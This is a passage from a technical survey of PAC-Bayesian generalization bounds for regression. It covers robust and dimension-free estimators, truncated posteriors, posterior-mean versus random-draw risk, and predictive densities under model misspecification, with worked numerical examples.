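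Since η is of order √(κ[d + ln(1/δ)]/n), the excess risk is of order κ[d + ln(1/δ)]/n. Unlike the min–max theorem, this result doesn't restrict the coefficients to a bounded set. An analyst who knows κ can also compute a bound on the excess risk from the data by replacing R(w\*) with the estimated risk of w and dividing the factor in front by 1 + η. The constants are still large, and in the running example with 95% confidence, it takes about 51,000 points for the bound to fall below 0.25, the excess risk of predicting zero.

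Catoni tested a simplified robust estimator on the line y = x + 1, with inputs from N(0, 100). The noise had variance 1 for 90% of the points and 900 for the rest. In 500 trials with 100 points each, the mean excess risk was 1.7 for least squares and under 1.1 for the robust estimator. The robust estimator repeatedly estimates the entries of the Gram matrix, each time along the eigenvectors of the previous estimate. It lacks the theorem's guarantee, which would require about 95,000 points for this noise.

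The same work gives the exact rate for ordinary least squares under moment conditions. If the noise depends on the inputs, the excess risk can differ from σ²d/n by an arbitrarily large or small factor, even in large samples. In the earlier variant of the running example, with noise variance 0.25x² at x, this factor is 3.

### Bounds that do not depend on the dimension

When most of the variation lies in a few directions, the number of inputs is too large a measure of the problem's difficulty. Catoni and Giulini (2017), in *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Matrices, Vectors, and Linear Least Squares Regression*, replace the number of inputs in their bounds with moments of the data. Their basic problem is to estimate the mean of a random vector X, and they estimate its component along each unit vector u separately.

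For each direction u, they draw a perturbed direction u′ from a Gaussian centred at u with variance 1/b in every coordinate. They estimate the mean of u·X by averaging ψ(αu′·X_i)/α over the data and over u′. Their ψ equals x − x³/6 for |x| ≤ √2 and is constant beyond that range on each side. It satisfies the same two inequalities, and its average over a Gaussian has an explicit formula, so the estimate in any one direction can be computed without random sampling.

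The Gaussian around u acts as the posterior, and a Gaussian around zero acts as the prior. Both are devices of the proof and have nothing to do with beliefs about the data. Their KL divergence is b/2 for every u, whatever the dimension. The perturbation adds E[‖X‖²]/b to the second moment of u·X. If the second moment is at most v in every direction and E[‖X‖²] is at most T, the PAC-Bayesian inequality limits the error in every direction by

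(α/2)(v + T/b) + [b + 2 ln(1/δ)]/(2αn).

The best choices of α and b reduce this to

√(T/n) + √(2v ln(1/δ)/n).

Any vector consistent with all of these estimates is then within twice this distance of the true mean. The confidence term multiplies only v, which can be much smaller than T.

For example, suppose that X has 1,000 uncorrelated coordinates with second moments 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. Then v = 1 and T = 1.64. With n = 1000 and δ = 0.001, the error of the estimated vector is at most 0.32, while Chebyshev's inequality gives a bound of 1.28 for the sample mean. Gábor Lugosi and Shahar Mendelson had already found an estimator with a dimension-free bound, but Catoni and Giulini note that this estimator is hard to compute and that its bound has large constants.

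They extend the method to random matrices, measuring the error by its largest effect on any vector of length 1. For a 100 by 50 matrix with independent entries of mean zero, the complexity term is 600 plus ln(1/δ), compared with 5,000 if the matrix is treated as a long vector. They also give an adaptive version for unknown v and T. At δ = 0.01, a guess that is wrong by a factor of a million makes the bound at most about 1.6 times what an ideal choice of α would give. But the analyst can't evaluate that bound without knowing the moments.

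### A truncated posterior and the ordinary one

Truncation can also be built into a posterior. *Linear regression through PAC-Bayesian truncation* starts from a uniform prior on a bounded set of linear predictors and compares each f with competitors f′ drawn from the same prior. With

W_i = α[(y_i − f(x_i))² − (y_i − f′(x_i))²],

the posterior density of f is proportional to 1/A(f), where A(f) is the average over f′ of the product of 1/(1 − W_i + W_i²/2) over the data. When the W_i are small, each factor is close to exp(W_i), and the result is close to the Gibbs posterior with weight αn. But no factor can exceed 2, so a single point can only do limited damage to a good predictor.

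Suppose that the best linear predictor belongs to the model, that its mean squared error is at most σ² at every x, and that no two predictors in the model ever differ by more than H. With probability at least 1 − δ, the excess risk of a predictor drawn from this posterior is at most

(2σ + H)²[8.3d + 12.5 ln(2/δ)]/n.

The noise needs no finite moments beyond the second, but its variance must be bounded by the same constant at every x. A finite overall variance of y is not enough for this rate. If |x| is at most 3 in the running example and w lies between −1 and 1, then H = 6 and the bound is 6.7 at n = 400, falling below 0.25 at about n = 10,700. Computing the posterior requires an average over all competitors for each f, and a good approximation seemed impossible to Audibert and Catoni even in low dimensions.

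All of these methods change the estimator, so their excess-risk guarantees do not apply to an ordinary Bayesian posterior. Audibert and Catoni believe, but did not prove, that the ordinary Gibbs posterior cannot be robust to heavy-tailed noise. The running example shows how it can fail. Suppose that one of the 400 points, at x = 2, has an extra error of 100. This adds 200 to Σxy and moves the Bayesian posterior mean from 0.50 to 1.00. Because the model fixes the noise variance, the posterior standard deviation remains 0.025, and the 95% credible interval runs from 0.95 to 1.05.

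With α = 1/σ² = 4, the exact min–max estimator would give a slope of about 0.53 on these data. The α in the theorem is at most 0.0185 here, and with that value the slope would be about 0.83. Choosing α by the theorem therefore gives much less protection from the outlier than choosing it as in the simulations.

The upper bound on R(ρ) with the truncated empirical risk holds for every ρ, including the Bayesian posterior. It bounds the risk of the unmodified posterior, with the outlier still in the data, but it requires a limit on m(ρ) from outside the sample.

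## From a randomly drawn predictor to the posterior mean

Most of the bounds so far limit the risk of a predictor drawn at random from the posterior, but users of Bayesian regression normally predict with the posterior mean. For squared error, the risk of the mean is never higher than the average risk of a random draw, so the bounds also apply to the mean. With a capped loss, the mean can be worse than an average draw, and for neural networks the comparison needs a separate proof.

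### The variance identity

Write f̄(x) for the prediction at x averaged over the posterior. The error of a drawn predictor, y − f(x), is the error of the mean prediction, y − f̄(x), plus the deviation f̄(x) − f(x). The deviation averages to zero over the posterior, so the cross term disappears when we square the sum and average it:

average of (y − f(x))² = (y − f̄(x))² + variance of f(x) under ρ.

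Averaging over new data points gives

R(ρ) = R(f̄) + V,

where V is the posterior variance of the prediction, averaged over inputs. Every bound on the averaged squared error therefore also holds for the posterior mean, and is too high by V. In the running example, with E[x²] = 1, V is the posterior variance of w, or 0.0006. V does not depend on the outputs, so an analyst who knows the distribution of the inputs can subtract it from the bound.

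V is larger in larger models. Germain and colleagues split the training loss of Bayesian linear regression in the same way. When the data outweigh the prior, their variance term for squared error is about σ²d/n, where σ² is the model's noise variance and d is the number of coefficients. With 400 points and 100 coefficients instead of one, the variance term would be 0.0625, a quarter of the noise variance. They also note that Jensen's inequality gives R(f̄) ≤ R(ρ) for any convex loss, such as absolute error.

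The guarantee is weaker for classification, where the counterpart of the mean is a majority vote that weights each classifier by its posterior probability. When the vote is wrong, classifiers with at least half of the weight are wrong, so the averaged loss at that point is at least ½. The risk of the vote is therefore at most 2R(ρ). This bound can be nearly exact. For example, if classifiers with 51% of the weight are wrong on a fifth of the points and no classifier is wrong elsewhere, the averaged risk is 0.102 and the vote's risk is 0.20. The bound can also be very loose, since the vote is always right when classifiers with 49% of the weight are wrong at every point, even though the averaged risk is 0.49.

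Leblanc and Germain (2025), in *A Framework for PAC-Bayes Derandomization*, replace the factor with an exact relation. Let a be the averaged error rate on points that a given classifier gets right, and b the rate on points that it gets wrong. The risk of that classifier is then

(R(ρ) − a)/(b − a).

For a majority vote, a is at least 0 and b is at least ½, so the limit is at worst twice R(ρ). If R(ρ) is 0.15 and the analyst can show that a is at least 0.05 and b at least 0.6, the limit falls from 0.30 to 0.18. In experiments, the method gave bounds up to twice as tight as the usual alternatives, sometimes with lower accuracy.

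### Why a capped loss needs a repair

Squared error capped at B is not convex, because it stops rising when the error reaches √B. If B = 4, and 99% of the posterior predicts some point exactly while the other 1% misses it by 200, the capped loss averaged over the posterior is 0.04. The mean prediction misses by 2, so its capped loss is 4. The capped bound of 0.514 therefore does not automatically apply to the posterior mean.

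The following inequality repairs it. For any numbers a and b and any t > 0,

min((a + b)², B) ≤ (1 + t) min(a², B) + (1 + 1/t) b².

The proof uses 2ab ≤ ta² + b²/t, which holds because (√t a − b/√t)² is never negative. Adding a² + b² to both sides gives (a + b)² ≤ (1 + t)a² + (1 + 1/t)b², which proves the case a² ≤ B. If a² exceeds B, the right-hand side of the original inequality is at least (1 + t)B, and the left-hand side is at most B.

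Now let a be the error of a drawn line, y − f(x), and b its deviation from the mean prediction, f(x) − f̄(x), so that a + b is the error of the mean. Averaging over the posterior and over new data gives

capped risk of the mean ≤ (1 + t) × averaged capped risk + (1 + 1/t)V.

The inequality holds for every t at once, so the analyst may choose t after seeing the data. If C is the bound on the averaged capped risk, the best choice is t = √(V/C), and the right-hand side becomes (√C + √V)². In the running example, with E[x²] = 1, this is

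(0.717 + 0.025)² = 0.550.

The repair raises the bound from 0.514 to 0.550 and requires an upper limit on E[x²] that doesn't come from the sample. If the analyst could assume only that E[x²] is at most 2, the bound would be 0.566.

Because √V enters the formula, a wide posterior now loosens the bound more. Tempering with a learning rate of 0.1 lowered the bound for a drawn line to 0.502, but the same posterior gives a bound of 0.620 for its mean. The bound holds for every ρ, so the analyst can keep the Bayesian mean as the predictor and tighten its bound by using a Gaussian around it with half the Bayesian standard deviation. The KL divergence rises to 4.01 and the bound for a drawn line to 0.525, but the bound for the mean falls to 0.543.

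The increase in loss from using the mean prediction instead of a random draw depends on the standard deviation because the capped loss has a kink. Suppose the mean prediction misses a point with x = 1 by exactly 2. Half of the drawn lines then come closer to the point, and the capped loss of the other half is no higher than that of the mean. The averaged loss is therefore about 0.04 below the loss of the mean, although V is only 0.0006.

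A smooth loss avoids most of this penalty. One example is 4[1 − exp(−error²/4)], a rescaled version of the loss that Reeb and colleagues used in some of their experiments. It never exceeds the squared error or 4, so the calculation that gave 0.514 applies to it unchanged. Its second derivative is never below −0.893, so adding 0.447 × error² makes it convex. Jensen's inequality then shows that the mean's risk exceeds the averaged risk by at most 0.447V, or 0.0003. The guarantee now applies to a smaller loss, in which an error of 2 counts as 2.53 instead of 4.

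### Predictive densities when the model is wrong

A Bayesian regression can also predict a whole density for the output. The posterior predictive density at x is the average of p(y|x,w) over w drawn from the posterior. Since −ln is convex, Jensen's inequality gives

−ln[average of p(y|x,w)] ≤ average of −ln p(y|x,w).

The log loss of the predictive density is therefore no larger than the averaged log loss, so any upper bound on the average also holds for the predictive density. But the posterior with the smallest averaged log loss may not give the best predictive density.

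Masegosa (2019), in *Learning under Model Misspecification*, explains when the distribution ρ that minimizes the averaged log loss also minimizes the log loss of the predictive density. The averaged loss is linear in ρ, so a distribution concentrated on the single best parameter value minimizes it, and the Bayesian posterior approaches that distribution as data accumulate. The same distribution is optimal for the predictive density if no mixture of parameter values predicts better than the best single one. This condition holds when the model is correct but may fail when it is misspecified.

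A variant of the running example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that every x is 1 or −1 and the true coefficient is 0.5, but the noise variance is 1 and the model still assumes 0.25. The expected log losses are:

| Posterior for w | Averaged log loss | Log loss of the predictive density |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule, about N(0.5, 0.0006) | 2.23 | 2.22 |
| N(0.5, 0.75) | 3.73 | 1.42 |

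The wide posterior compensates for the noise missing from the model. Its predictive density has variance 0.25 + 0.75 = 1 and matches the true density exactly, but a bound on the averaged loss is much lower for the narrow posterior. Tempering does not solve this problem, because a learning rate low enough to give a posterior variance of 0.75 at n = 400 would also pull the posterior mean from 0.50 to about 0.125. The problem does not arise for point predictions under squared error, because both posteriors in the table predict 0.5x.

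In some cases the data make the predictive density worse. *Better together?* (2017) gives an example in which the predictive density is N(0,2) under the prior and approaches N(0,1) under the posterior. For various true distributions with mean zero, the prior predictive density is closer to the true distribution. *A Divergence-Based Method for Weighting and Averaging Model Predictions* (2026) describes the general difficulty as a logarithm in the "wrong" place, because standard PAC-Bayesian bounds average the logarithms instead of taking the logarithm of the average.

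Masegosa's remedy is a second-order version of Jensen's inequality, which subtracts a term that grows with the variance of p(y|x,w) under the posterior. Posteriors whose members disagree therefore get a larger correction. The proof requires the densities to have a common upper limit. In the example above, the correction for the wide posterior is only about 0.06, or 0.25 in a tighter version, so the narrow posterior still scores better under both. In Masegosa's experiments on image data, the second-order methods mostly predicted better than standard variational methods, except in CIFAR-10 classification, where none of the variational methods beat a single fitted network.

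In *PACᵐ-Bayes*, Morningstar, Alemi and Dillon draw m parameter values from the posterior, average the m densities at each training point and then take the logarithm of the average. With m = 1 this gives the usual averaged loss, and as m grows it approaches the loss of the predictive density. They tested the method on three regressions with 10,000 training points each, using a neural network whose noise variance was fixed. The table gives the KL divergence between the true distribution and the fitted predictive density.

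| What the model gets wrong | Averaged log loss | Masegosa's tighter version | PACᵐ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise variance too small | 46.2 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| Noise variance assumed constant | 20.33 | 1.16 | 0.03 |
| Two groups of outputs treated as one | 14.21 | 11.57 | 0.15 |

These errors were deliberately severe. On image data, where the errors were less contrived, the gains levelled off or reversed at large m. The bound behind the method also contains its own exponential-moment term, which the theory allows to grow with m.

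A later proposal scores the predictive density directly. McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, choose the ρ that minimizes

(log loss of the predictive density on the training data) + KL(ρ‖π)/n,

and extend the method to other scoring rules. If the model is correct, their posterior concentrates on the true parameter value. If it is wrong in a way that a mixture can improve, the posterior keeps a positive width however much data arrives. In the example with understated noise, the best mixture is N(0.5, 0.75). They object that Masegosa's method and PACᵐ approximate both the loss and the posterior, which makes the predictions worse.

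The new posterior is harder to compute. It has no explicit density, and a new data point does not lead to a simple update as it does under Bayes' rule. *Gibbs representations of predictively oriented posteriors* (2026) confirms that standard sampling algorithms cannot compute it, and McLatchie and colleagues developed a special one. *Bayesian Analysis Unqualified* (2026), which examines the method's Bayesian foundations, adds that the original theory relies on a convex loss, although the construction does not.

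### A bound at the posterior mean for smooth losses

In linear regression, averaging the coefficients gives the same predictor as averaging the predictions. In a neural network, the two differ. Averaging the outputs requires many networks, so users often prefer the single network whose parameters are the posterior means, w̄. The loss is generally not convex in the parameters, so Jensen's inequality does not apply. Earlier work on classification avoided this problem by using margins, which measure how far the score of the correct class exceeds the others. Disintegrated bounds are another option, but they cover a single predictor drawn once from the posterior, not the one at the mean.

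In *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds*, Lemire Paquin, Chaib-draa and Giguère start from an exact decomposition. Adding and subtracting the averaged risks turns the general inequality into

R(w̄) ≤ r(w̄) + Ω + [KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ) + Ψ]/λ,

where

Ω = [R(w̄) − R(ρ)] − [r(w̄) − r(ρ)].

The Jensen gap is the loss at the posterior mean minus the loss averaged over the posterior, and Ω is the average gap on new data minus the average gap on the training data. For squared error in the running example, the gap at each point is −s²x², where s² is the posterior variance, so Ω is s² times the difference between the sample average of x² and E[x²]. Both are 1 here, so Ω is zero, and the bound contains the training error of the posterior mean, 0.2500, instead of the training error averaged over the posterior, 0.2506.

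In general Ω depends on the unknown distribution. Lemire Paquin and colleagues limit it for all posterior means in a ball of fixed radius, using the Rademacher complexity of the Jensen gaps. Their main theorem assumes that

- the slope of the loss has a fixed maximum and changes at a limited rate,
- each predictor has bounded outputs, and
- the posterior is Gaussian with the same fixed variance in every direction.

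The limit on Ω shrinks like 1/√n. It grows with the width of the posterior, the radius of the ball and the sensitivity of the network's outputs to its parameters, measured by first and second derivatives. Squared error violates the condition on the slope, and capped squared error violates the condition on the slope's rate of change.

For linear regression they therefore use the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. In the running example, suppose that |x| and |y| are at most 3, the slope lies between −1 and 1, and the loss is error²/2 up to an error of 1. At δ = 0.05, the theorem's bound for the posterior mean is about 0.81, even with the best posterior width. Predicting zero everywhere has a training loss of at most 0.25. Because the Huber loss is convex, Jensen's inequality also applies and, with the same bound on Ψ, gives a bound of 0.62.

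They argue that their method can help even with convex losses, because the direct route leaves the term r(ρ) − r(w̄), which need not shrink as n grows. This is true of a posterior with a fixed width, but the Bayesian posterior in the running example narrows as n grows, so for squared error the term falls like 1/n.

In the classification experiments, the version based on the inverted Bernoulli bound was tighter than a standard Rademacher bound at every radius shown for linear classifiers of handwritten digits. For networks with one hidden layer, every bound equalled 1 at the true sample size, so the researchers compared the bounds as if there were 6 billion or 100 billion training points. They also replaced some theoretical maxima with the largest values seen during training, so the results are not guarantees. As the hidden layer became wider, their bound grew more slowly than a margin bound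 by Biggs and Guedj, while the test error fell slightly.

The derivatives in the bound were more useful as a training penalty. On CIFAR-10, with batches of 4,096 images, adding the penalty raised test accuracy from 78.8% to between 81.2% and 81.7%, averaged over three runs.
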